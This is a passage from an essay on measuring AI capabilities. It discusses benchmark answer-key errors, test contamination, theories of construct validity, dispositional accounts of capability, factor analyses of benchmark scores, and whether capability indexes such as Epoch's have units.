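Mistakes like these are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues, mostly at Yale, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on six physics benchmarks. The physicists found that in 194 cases the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous or incomplete. They attributed another 95 to faulty grading and only 19 to the model.

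In one of the grading errors, a problem asked for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth resting on top. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the grading program compares how expressions are written, so it scored the answer zero. Another question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which convention to use, and that choice changes the result by a factor of four.

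Corrections like these can change which model looks best. On 100 problems from the PHYBench benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 26.5 percent, 20 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 87 problems kept after the audit, with proper grading, it scored 90.2 percent and Gemini scored 89.9.

The corrected scores may be a little too high. On four of the six benchmarks, including PHYBench, the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answer that was marked right because it happened to match a wrong key. But the argument depends only on some marks being clearly mistaken, as in the rope question.

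### Is a correction only a change of procedure?

An operationalist will dispute the third premise. On this view, Chandra and colleagues replaced one procedure with another when they compared answers with the new key instead of the old one. The physicists happened to prefer the new procedure, but they could have preferred it even if the scores measured no underlying quantity.

An operationalist who gives this reply has to explain why we prefer one answer key to another. Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. No model solved it, and the organisers concede that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question. If they had changed the key to match Astra's answer, that would have been another procedure, on which Astra scored 50 out of 50, but everyone would have called it cheating. Correcting the specialists'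 old derivations was different because those derivations contained errors. An operationalist who accepts that reason has admitted that a physics problem has a right answer regardless of the key.

The operationalist could define the right answer as the one experts settle on after checking, but experts also wrote the first answer key, so the definition would have to require enough checking. "After enough checking" does not name a procedure that anyone has carried out, and Bridgman had the same problem with "more carefully".

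So the reply fails, but wrong answer keys show only that the share of answers marked right differs from the share that are right. Both shares are facts about the same 50 problems. Someone could accept this, define the score as the share of these problems that the model actually solved, and still deny that skill in physics exists. Leaked items and training for the test are harder to reconcile with that view.

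### Leaked items and training for the test

Language models learn from large collections of text that often include test questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate it with Kevin, who is trying to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin gets every vase right, but only because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels, so his success is no evidence that he can spot a forgery. In a real case they mention, researchers testing whether GPT-4 could tell causes from effects found that it had largely memorised the dataset.

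The key is correct here and so are all of Kevin's answers. His score is misleading only for someone who wants to know about vases he has not seen. Statisticians have a standard way of putting this, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply to benchmarks. Let f be the model, let the test have n items, each a question xᵢ with a correct answer yᵢ, and let ℓ be the penalty, which can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error rate on the test is

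R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and the expected error is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where X and Y are a fresh question and its answer from the same source, and E is the average over everything the source could supply. The first number is a good estimate of the second if the test items are independent of the model, come at random from that one source, and are numerous enough. Training a model on the test items breaks the first condition.

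A test can misestimate R(f), the expected error, so anyone who discounts leaked items has already given up strict operationalism. This departure is modest because R(f) still depends on a source of questions and a scoring rule. If a tenth of the source's answers are wrong, R(f) counts disagreement with them as error.

Repeating the test won't expose a leak either. In the simplest model from psychology, an observed score is a true score plus an error, and the errors average out to zero. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that this model suits people better than language models, whose errors are often systematic. For instance, the errors vary with the wording of a question, and most benchmarks use a single wording. A memorised answer likewise raises the score on every run, and a wrong answer key lowers it. Averaging a hundred runs therefore gives a very precise figure with the same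 bias. Jo and Wilson conclude that reading a score as a capability presupposes a theory of what the capability is and how scores depart from it.

TheoPhysEval used unpublished problems to avoid leaks, but some of the specialists had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule leakage out. Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web search, although many rely on formulas from particular papers, and Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Memorising formulas does not invalidate the test as memorising answers would, because knowing formulas is part of being good at physics.

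A developer can also train for the test without using its items, by training a model on thousands of very similar problems. This is harder to detect. Testing the model on fresh problems from the same source will not expose it, because the model really has got better at problems from that source. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares this to teaching to the test in schools. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that a worse model may outscore a better one because its training prepared it better for that particular test.

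The practices in the second premise therefore commit people to different things. An error in the answer key matters to anyone who cares whether the answers to these particular questions are right. A leaked test matters to someone who cares about other problems of the same kind. Training for the test matters only to someone who cares about other kinds of problems, and that person needs an idea of what the different kinds have in common.

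None of this proves that they have anything in common. Astrologers also correct mistakes, such as a horoscope cast for the wrong hour of birth, but the corrected horoscope doesn't track anything in the person's character either. The argument from error shows what people are trying to measure, but they could be trying to measure something that doesn't exist. This is hardly a worry for right answers, and the error rate on fresh items exists wherever there is a definite source of items, but it is much less certain that "reasoning" exists.

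### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists call a property like reasoning ability a construct, meaning that researchers infer it from test results because nobody can observe it directly. They have long disagreed about what makes a test of a construct valid. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three of their accounts of validity and asks which one suits language models.

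Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest of these accounts of construct validity in 1955. They applied Hempel's picture of a theory as a network of knots and threads to psychology, holding that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of laws and correlations. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the network from a leading theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, judging syllogisms and planning several moves ahead. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, while emotional intelligence is separate. A reasoning benchmark would combine tests of the narrower tasks, and it would be valid if models' scores on it were related to their other scores as the network predicts.

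Suppose a model does extremely well on the reasoning tests and very badly on working memory, as some studies suggest can happen. Either the tests are poor or the human network does not fit language models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) supports him with the finding that capability benchmarks with the same label often agree no better than benchmarks with different labels. But he accepts that the network may also need revising, which on this account would change what "reasoning" means.

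Freiesleben's reason for starting from a theory of humans is that people who hear that a model can reason will understand the word as they would of a person, and will expect the abilities that go with it. This seems a good reason to test whether models show the human pattern of abilities, and an equally good reason to stop using the word if they don't.

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, applied validity to the conclusions people draw from a test rather than to the test itself, so a score is valid or invalid only for a particular inference. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is decent evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because both require similar techniques. The score is weak evidence that the system reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning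 also takes common sense and an ability to adapt, which Olympiad problems hardly test.

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out Kane's method as four steps, repeated as needed: state the intended inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Someone applying the method to a "reasoning" score might accept it as a basis for choosing a model to fill in tax forms but reject it as proof of human-like thought.

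This is the most practical of the accounts, and it may be all a regulator or buyer needs. Freiesleben objects that it offers little help in working out what reasoning is. Someone has to list the conditions for "this model reasons well", which requires some idea of what reasoning involves. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

Denny Borsboom's 2004 account is the simplest to state and the most demanding. It holds that a test measures a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes its liquid expand. A reasoning benchmark would meet it only if models had something that deserves the name "reasoning" and having more of it made some models score higher.

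Borsboom thinks correlations can never be enough, however strong. He has a point. Schoolchildren with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age, but foot size doesn't measure vocabulary. Freiesleben replies that a common cause would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. Freiesleben thereby concedes that it is not sufficient.

He rejects Borsboom's account mainly because nobody has found such a cause. Researchers studying the inner workings of language models have identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. His argument could weaken as this research improves. He also assumes that you have to look inside a model to find out what causes its behaviour.

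### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris and colleagues deny that assumption. They treat capabilities as dispositions, properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. An untouched wine glass is fragile because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough. To measure its fragility, we need to find out how hard a blow would break it, which doesn't require a theory of glass.

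They apply the same idea to propensities, meaning what a system tends to do when it is able to do several things. The probability of success at a task depends on how demanding the task is, and this relation is the capability. The probability that a system will choose to do something depends on the incentives in the situation, and this relation is the propensity. In both cases they write

p(v | π, θ)

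where v is the behaviour, π stands for the features of the situation and θ for the properties of the system. Measuring a disposition takes three steps:

1. Propose which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
2. Define and measure those features without using the system's own results.
3. Vary them, and record how the probability of the behaviour changes.

For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying is needed. A test might contain equal numbers of two-, four-, six-, eight- and ten-digit sums. If model A solves every sum of up to six digits and none of the longer ones, while model B solves 60 percent at every length, both score 60 percent. But A is more reliable on short sums, and only B has much chance of solving twelve-digit ones. The capability is the whole curve of accuracy against length, and the average leaves out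 most of that information.

An average score also doesn't show why a model failed. In one question from the Yale audit, GPT-5.6 Sol had to find three numbers from particle physics and add them. On all four attempts it correctly found 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead. These answers got the same score as if the model hadn't known the physics, although it seems to have lost track of what the question asked for.

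As an example of a propensity, Voudouris and colleagues consider whether a model under pressure will give instructions that its developer has forbidden. An experimenter could vary how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the need seems and whether someone seems to be watching. None of this makes the instructions harder to write, so a change in the model's behaviour would reflect its inclination. Companies often look for dangerous behaviour by collecting a few prompts that trick the model into answering. This shows that a failure is possible, but not how close the model is to failing in ordinary use.

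They compare ordinary benchmarks to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. Someone gathers eight indicators: some glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate, and a couple of hands. Five of the eight react, so the person reports a temperature of 62.5 percent. The figure depends on which objects were available, and nobody could use it to predict whether a ninth would react.

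The comparison supports benchmarks more than they intend. As they admit, hotter tea would set off more of the indicators, so the resulting number does correlate with temperature. Anyone who used the same eight objects every time could rank cups of tea roughly by temperature. The number therefore measures something real, though poorly, and a strict operationalist would not accept even that.

The first step is harder because, as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge, no mature theory specifies which features of a mathematical problem make it hard for a language model. For sums, length and carrying are plausible guesses. For reasoning, even counting the steps is difficult, because the same proof can take five lines or fifty depending on who writes it out. Defining hard problems as those that models fail would make the second step circular. Voudouris and colleagues compare the situation to early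 work on thermometers, in which people made progress despite mistaken theories of heat because they stated their assumptions and could correct them.

A good theory would be useful for capabilities that are too dangerous to test directly, such as designing a virus. An evaluator could vary the same demands across harmless tasks and extend the resulting curve to the dangerous task. This requires harmless tasks with the same demands, and a curve that keeps its shape outside the tested range. The second condition may not hold, since Model A's curve fell from 100 percent to zero between six and eight digits.

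### What "the model can do it" means

Voudouris and colleagues want a curve, whereas Harding and Sharadin ask what makes a plain claim like "the model is able to do X" true. They think most people in machine learning accept too weak a standard, roughly that the model reliably does X under some conditions. By that standard, Kevin can sort vases because he reliably sorts the ones he has memorised, and a model can add because it reliably gives the correct sum when prompted with "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?"

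They therefore add a condition. A model is able to do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of cases whenever it tries. A model tries to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. Trying in this sense doesn't imply a will or a mind, and a model can try and fail.

An evaluator can test whether a model is trying to add by changing the question in two ways. If it is, its output should change when 23 becomes 24 but stay the same when "+" becomes "plus", because only the first change affects the sum. The model that follows the order to write 57 fails the first check because it would still write 57. The evaluator discards such outputs, along with refusals, and measures how often the rest are right.

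BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Thomas McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. In 2019 they wrote examples where these shortcuts give the wrong answer, and BERT's performance dropped.

On this account, a benchmark can supply evidence of an ability but cannot define it. Most abilities, such as organising a particular person's calendar, have no benchmark, yet people still make true and false claims about them. The account also makes it much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. Reliable success under one set of conditions shows that the model has the ability, but a failure doesn't rule out that another prompt would have worked. If a filter blocks every harmful answer before it reaches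 the user, the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers, although the product as a whole lacks it.

The phrase "some background conditions" may be too broad. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt among these conditions, like the lighting in the room where Kevin examines the vases. That seems right for a prompt that tells the model to work step by step, but wrong for one that contains a chapter on the method with worked examples, since one might then say that the model can learn to do X. Prompts come in every length between these two, and it is hard to see which should count as background conditions.

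They acknowledge some limits of the test. In translation almost any change to the text matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. Two abilities that always produce the same behaviour will pass the same checks. And if a model tries on only a handful of questions, its success on those is weak evidence. These problems limit what anyone can learn from outputs, but the definition still holds, because a claim that a model can add can be false even if no one has yet thought of the question that would expose it.

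### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

All of these authors ask for some reason to connect a score with a capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often benchmark developers give one. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

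For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded what it was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed. Some of these entries required judgment. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 after correction for chance, where 1 would be perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

Of the 445 articles, 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers set a low bar, counting articles that used real-world tasks or suggested that their design better captured what users want, so the figure is the share of articles that argued for validity at all. Most articles (78.2 percent) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged that 47.8 percent of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness.

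Bean and colleagues also describe ways a benchmark can measure the wrong thing even when its answer key is correct. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a special format, so a model could give the right answer and still lose the mark for formatting. Others took their questions from exams written for people. The AIME, an American school competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it does not predict how well the model will handle larger numbers.

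Only 16.0 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This matters even to an operationalist, who has to know whether a second run of the same procedure would give the same ranking. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, to save time and money, and warn readers that they did. With web search, Astra solved 49 of their 50 problems and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. A model with a long-run success rate of 92 percent, the rate Opus 5.5 achieved here, would still solve 49 or 50 about one time in twelve if its successes were independent of each other. They are not always independent, as the open model GLM 5.3 shows. It solved 21 problems with web search and 26 without it, largely because it made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

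## Is there one general capability behind the scores?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the tasks look different. A single capability behind all the scores would explain this.

Psychologists have argued about the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. He proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. Statisticians use the term "general factor" for a single variable that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across many tests.

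### How factor analysis works

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per test. The researcher rescales each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so that a test marked out of 1,000 counts no more than one marked out of 10. The researcher then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

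Factor analysis is a way to find out whether a few unobserved variables could have produced these correlations. With one such variable, f, a model's score on test j is

zⱼ = λⱼ × f + eⱼ

Here λⱼ is the loading, which measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and eⱼ is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. If f also has a variance of 1 and the peculiar parts are unrelated to f and to each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.72 between the first two and 0.42 between the last two.

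A researcher has to infer the loadings from the correlations. With three tests, there are three correlations and three unknown loadings, so a solution usually exists and is weak evidence for a single factor. With four tests, there are six correlations, and one factor can reproduce them only if they satisfy certain equations. For instance, the correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4. In the example, both products are 0.3024. If the correlations don't fit a single factor, the researcher adds a second, then a third if needed.

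The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that comes from the factor. The sum of these squares over the tests shows how much of the variation the factor accounts for, but researchers report this in two ways. Principal component analysis, which Hobbhahn and his co-authors used to weight tests, gives a component's share of all the variance, including what is peculiar to one test. Factor analysis gives a factor's share of only the common variance, the part that tests have in common, so the two percentages are not comparable.

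A strong general factor looks like evidence for a single quantity because many different procedures lead to it. That was Bridgman's own test for whether something unobservable is real. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in human test scores. General factors that psychologists extracted from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly affects the factor.

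### Current models and the calendar

The corresponding figure for language models is higher. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard on which one firm, Artificial Analysis, tests all the models itself. The snapshot had enough scores for 421 configurations on twelve benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Zhu ran the main tests on only the 96 configurations that had all twelve scores. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and the first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance.

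Release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Zhu removed each benchmark's linear trend over time and repeated the analysis with three factors, because a single factor would account for all the common variance by construction. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, leaving 89 models, the share fell by 24 points.

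Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. In GDPval, for example, judges compare models' output on professional tasks. Zhu decided in advance to call these economic benchmarks distinct if they formed their own factor after the adjustment for date. They did not, because the data supported only one factor. In the three-factor version, all four loaded most heavily on the same factor, but so did a set of hard coding tasks and a test of broad knowledge. Those two loaded more heavily on it than two of the economic benchmarks did, so it is hard to call the factor economic.

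Zhu also hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The plain average of a model's other scores explained 77 percent of the variation, and three factors explained 81 percent. The gain is small, but its uncertainty interval excludes zero, and using two, four or five factors also improved the prediction. This is consistent with the finding of one factor, because with only 96 configurations a second factor has to be fairly large to stand out from chance, while a slight improvement in prediction is easier to detect.

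However, the gain depended on the prediction method. It appeared with two linear methods, which add up weighted inputs, but reversed with two decision-tree methods, which sort models into groups by thresholds. I give the linear result more weight because the linear methods predicted better overall and 96 cases are few for fitting decision trees.

Even so, the result is weak evidence about economic work in particular, because the gain was at least as large on the eight other benchmarks, and Zhu kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors of the fourth. The extra factors seem to carry some information about the whole set of tests.

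### Is the factor only model size?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined an older and much larger group of 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The tests were 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that range from spotting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variance, and 15 of the 19 parts loaded more heavily on it than on any other factor. It also tracked model size, with the logarithm of the number of parameters accounting for 47 percent of its variation.

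Kearns then subtracted from each score the part predicted by the model's size. The average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the number of factors worth keeping rose from five to six. Size therefore explains part of the agreement between the tests, but much of it remains among models of the same size.

Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor an illusory proxy for scale. The main evidence is a model of the scores that includes size, in which the largest factor accounts for only 41 percent of the common variance and the next for 36. But this model also transforms the scores, stretching differences near perfect marks and near the level of guessing. The transformation alone was enough to split the dominant factor, since a version with the transformation but without size gave shares of 41 and 37 percent. Zhu first attributed the drop from 72 to 41 percent to size,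 but later corrected this. In Zhu's own data, a similar transformation raised the first factor's share to 92 percent.

A variable can be real even if it increases with model size. Schoolchildren's height increases with age, and adjusting for age removes much of the variation in height, but height is not a proxy for age. If developers make models larger to make them more capable, adjusting for size also removes some of the variation in capability. Zhu acknowledges that the same is true of adjusting for release date.

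Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same leaderboard. They compared six structures on individual questions from six benchmarks and preferred one with a general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor was stable across samples of questions and rose reliably with model size, which they take as a finding about general capability. They also warn that many entries are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so 4,000 entries are much weaker evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would be. This warning applies equally to Kearns's results.

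### Why researchers count one, three or eight

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, although their model fitted the data poorly. Kearns reports that in 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found one general factor, plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight factors, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment.

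| Study | Models | Tests | How they chose the number | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Comparison of structures set in advance | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85 percent of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

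Some disagreement about the number of factors is inevitable, because real correlations never fit a few factors exactly and each extra factor improves the fit a little, so someone has to decide when to stop. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. In Zhu's data, the second factor accounted for 0.91 times the variance of a single test, while the second factor in random data could account for 1.57 times, so Zhu kept one factor. A third rule, the Bayesian information criterion, rewards fit and penalises complexity, and it selected four factors for the same 96 configurations.

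The number of factors also depends on the choice of models and tests, even when the same rule is used to count them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used parallel analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75 percent of the variance. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a first factor that explained almost 70 percent of the variance in another dataset. Parallel analysis allowed up to three factors there, and the number that predicted best varied. Adding six translation tests to a set of benchmarks would probably produce a translation factor.

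Two researchers can agree on the number of factors and still disagree about what the factors are, because they can rotate the factors into new combinations that fit the correlations equally well. Similarly, a position on a map takes two numbers, but these can be distances north and east or distances north-east and north-west. Maimon and colleagues accordingly say that their eight skills are not the only correct division. The number of factors is useful for describing a dataset, but it is not a count of the abilities inside a model.

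### What all the models share

A deeper difficulty is that factor analysis works only on differences between models. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, make this objection in a technical blog post. If every model has some ability, that ability explains none of the differences in their scores, just as having legs doesn't explain why one runner beats another. No factor will therefore represent it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks.

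The strength of a factor also depends on which models are in the population. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general level and a test-specific part with a variance of 1. If the general levels have a variance of 9, any two tests correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. With twelve tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + 11r)/12, which here is 91 percent. If we keep only models at similar levels, so that the variance of the levels falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5 and the share to 54 percent, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

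Zhu's 79.4 percent therefore describes a particular mix of strong and weak, old and new models, not how general today's models are. Krakauer shows that this kind of figure can change greatly with the models chosen. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 percent among four models from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when developers trained them to reason at length, but concedes that the samples are too small to confirm it.

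The ADeLe Team also think it inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three capabilities and that their abilities are "jagged", meaning surprisingly strong in some places and weak in others. But both can be true of the same scores. If all models are good at algebra and bad at reading clocks, and better models are somewhat better at both, the analysis will find one factor but won't show the jaggedness, because all the models share it.

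Their remedy is to define 18 capabilities in advance, such as attention and knowledge of natural science, and measure how demanding a task each model can manage for each one. An ability that all models share would still get a score. Someone has to choose the 18 capabilities, but the choice no longer depends on which models are on a leaderboard.

### A cause or a summary?

Even a strong factor in a well-chosen population need not be a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same correlations. If each test draws on a random 800 of 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, any two tests share about 640 of them and correlate at about 640/800, or 0.8. With twelve such tests, the first component would account for about 82 percent of the variance, close to what Zhu found, even though none of the abilities is general.

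One could still call the total of the 1,000 abilities "general capability". It would be a legitimate quantity, as a person's wealth is, even though wealth is only the sum of things like a house, savings and a car. But the total would not cause the abilities it sums, so raising it would mean raising particular abilities, and no one could tell from the total alone which ones a model lacked.

Shared training practices could also produce the factor. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and work towards the same known benchmarks. A company with more chips, better data and more staff can improve its model's mathematics, coding and translation together, even if the three skills are unrelated inside the model. Similarly, countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in cycling, because they have more people and money. Their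 medal counts would yield a general factor with a real common cause, but that cause would not be a general sporting ability.

A realist, who thinks the factor names something that exists, can reply that if a summary predicts new tests, we have some reason to think it reflects something real. Zhu's results support this. The average of the other benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variation in the hidden economic scores, while release timing and scale explained 46 percent, so the average contains information that timing and scale do not. However, this evidence supports the plain average, not the first of Zhu's three factors, which explained only 11 percent on its own.

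Successful prediction is good evidence that the agreement between benchmarks is not an accident. It is a reason to believe that something stable lies behind the scores, and it justifies using an average to guess how a model will do on similar work. But it does not show whether that something is one ability, many abilities or the developer's budget, because swimming medals predict cycling medals too, and overlapping tests predict one another.

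To distinguish a mechanism from a statistical summary, Krakauer proposes removing the general factor and checking whether the remaining correlations keep the same pattern from one generation of models to the next. In a comparison of eight models from one generation with seven from the next, some did and some did not. Krakauer also takes the mostly negative correlations that remain in the full sample, which average −0.24, as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the factor can produce such correlations even without specialisation. When five tests load almost equally on a component, removing it leaves remainders that sum to nearly zero for each model, so if one is high, the others must on average be low. If the remainders also have similar variances, their average correlation must be close to −0.25.

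Experiments on models would be more informative than further correlations. A developer could train many models with the same data, size and compute, varying only the random starting values and the order of the text. If a strong general factor still appeared among them, differences in data, size or compute could not explain it. Overlap between tests still could, so the developer would also have to train models on one subject and test them on others. If training on geometry alone raised scores in law, translation and programming, roughly in proportion to those tests' loadings on the general factor, a common cause would be more plausible.

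When Thomson Reuters trained Qwen3.5 further, its average score rose but its coding score fell. Hardy and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did better on the factor specific to instruction-following and worse on one specific to puzzles in long stories, though they compared existing models rather than running an experiment. Neither case rules out a general ability, since a person can get better at chess and worse at French without any change in general intelligence.

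Kearns suggests intervening on the circuits inside models that researchers have linked to particular capabilities. If disabling one mechanism lowered every test score in proportion to that test's loading on the general factor, that would be good evidence that the factor is a cause. If each mechanism affected only a few tests, and many mechanisms together accounted for the correlations, Godfrey Thomson's explanation would be better.

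## Does capability have units?

Even if a single general capability lies behind the scores, it is easier to say which of two models has more of it than how much more. Hardly anyone doubts that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4, or GPT-4 than GPT-3, but it is much less clear which step was bigger.

Whether capability has units matters because many claims about AI are claims about speed. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Advancing twice as fast means gaining twice as much capability per month, and comparing those gains requires a unit.

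In August 2026 the researcher Gregory Lewis argued that claims about the pace of AI progress require a unit of capability, and that nobody has one. Progress is steady if capability gains the same amount each year, and it accelerates if the gains grow. Both claims compare differences in capability, so they need an interval scale. Progress is exponential if capability grows by the same factor each year, and that claim needs a ratio scale.

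He then asks what we can infer from the available numbers. A test score is linked to skill at that kind of question, and that skill is linked to whatever people care about. Both links can be loose if we only want a ranking. To infer differences or multiples in what people care about from those in the scores, we would need links almost as strict as laws of nature. Links are sometimes that strict. In sprinting, halving your time over 100 metres makes you about twice as fast, but a footballer who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good at football.

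Lewis thinks that for AI we know little more about these links than that higher scores tend to go with more capability. The measures therefore fix only the order of capabilities, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. Suppose models released in three successive years have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, so that progress is steady. We can change the rate of progress by rescaling these numbers, without changing which model is best. Squaring them gives 1, 4 and 9, and progress accelerates. Taking their square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and progress slows down. Raising 10 to the power of each original number gives 10, 100 and 1,000, and progress is exponential.

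### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The obvious reply is that some measures do better than a raw score. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests, so they put models and benchmarks on one scale:

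score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88 percent, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27 percent. The same formula converts scores back into distances, so two models that score 88 and 27 percent on the benchmark are 3 units apart.

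C, D and α are all unknown at the start. A program adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark help us compare the two, much as footballers who have played in two leagues help us compare the leagues.

In item response theory, psychologists and exam boards use nearly the same equation for a person's chance of answering a single question correctly. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight, even though no model's answers had changed.

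The fit can't determine the zero or the size of the unit. Adding 5 to every capability C and difficulty D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope α. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving one old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

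An index with this much freedom would still be an interval scale, and Epoch AI treats it as one. Epoch says that a value means nothing on its own, but that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It also says that other things we care about may not change linearly with the index.

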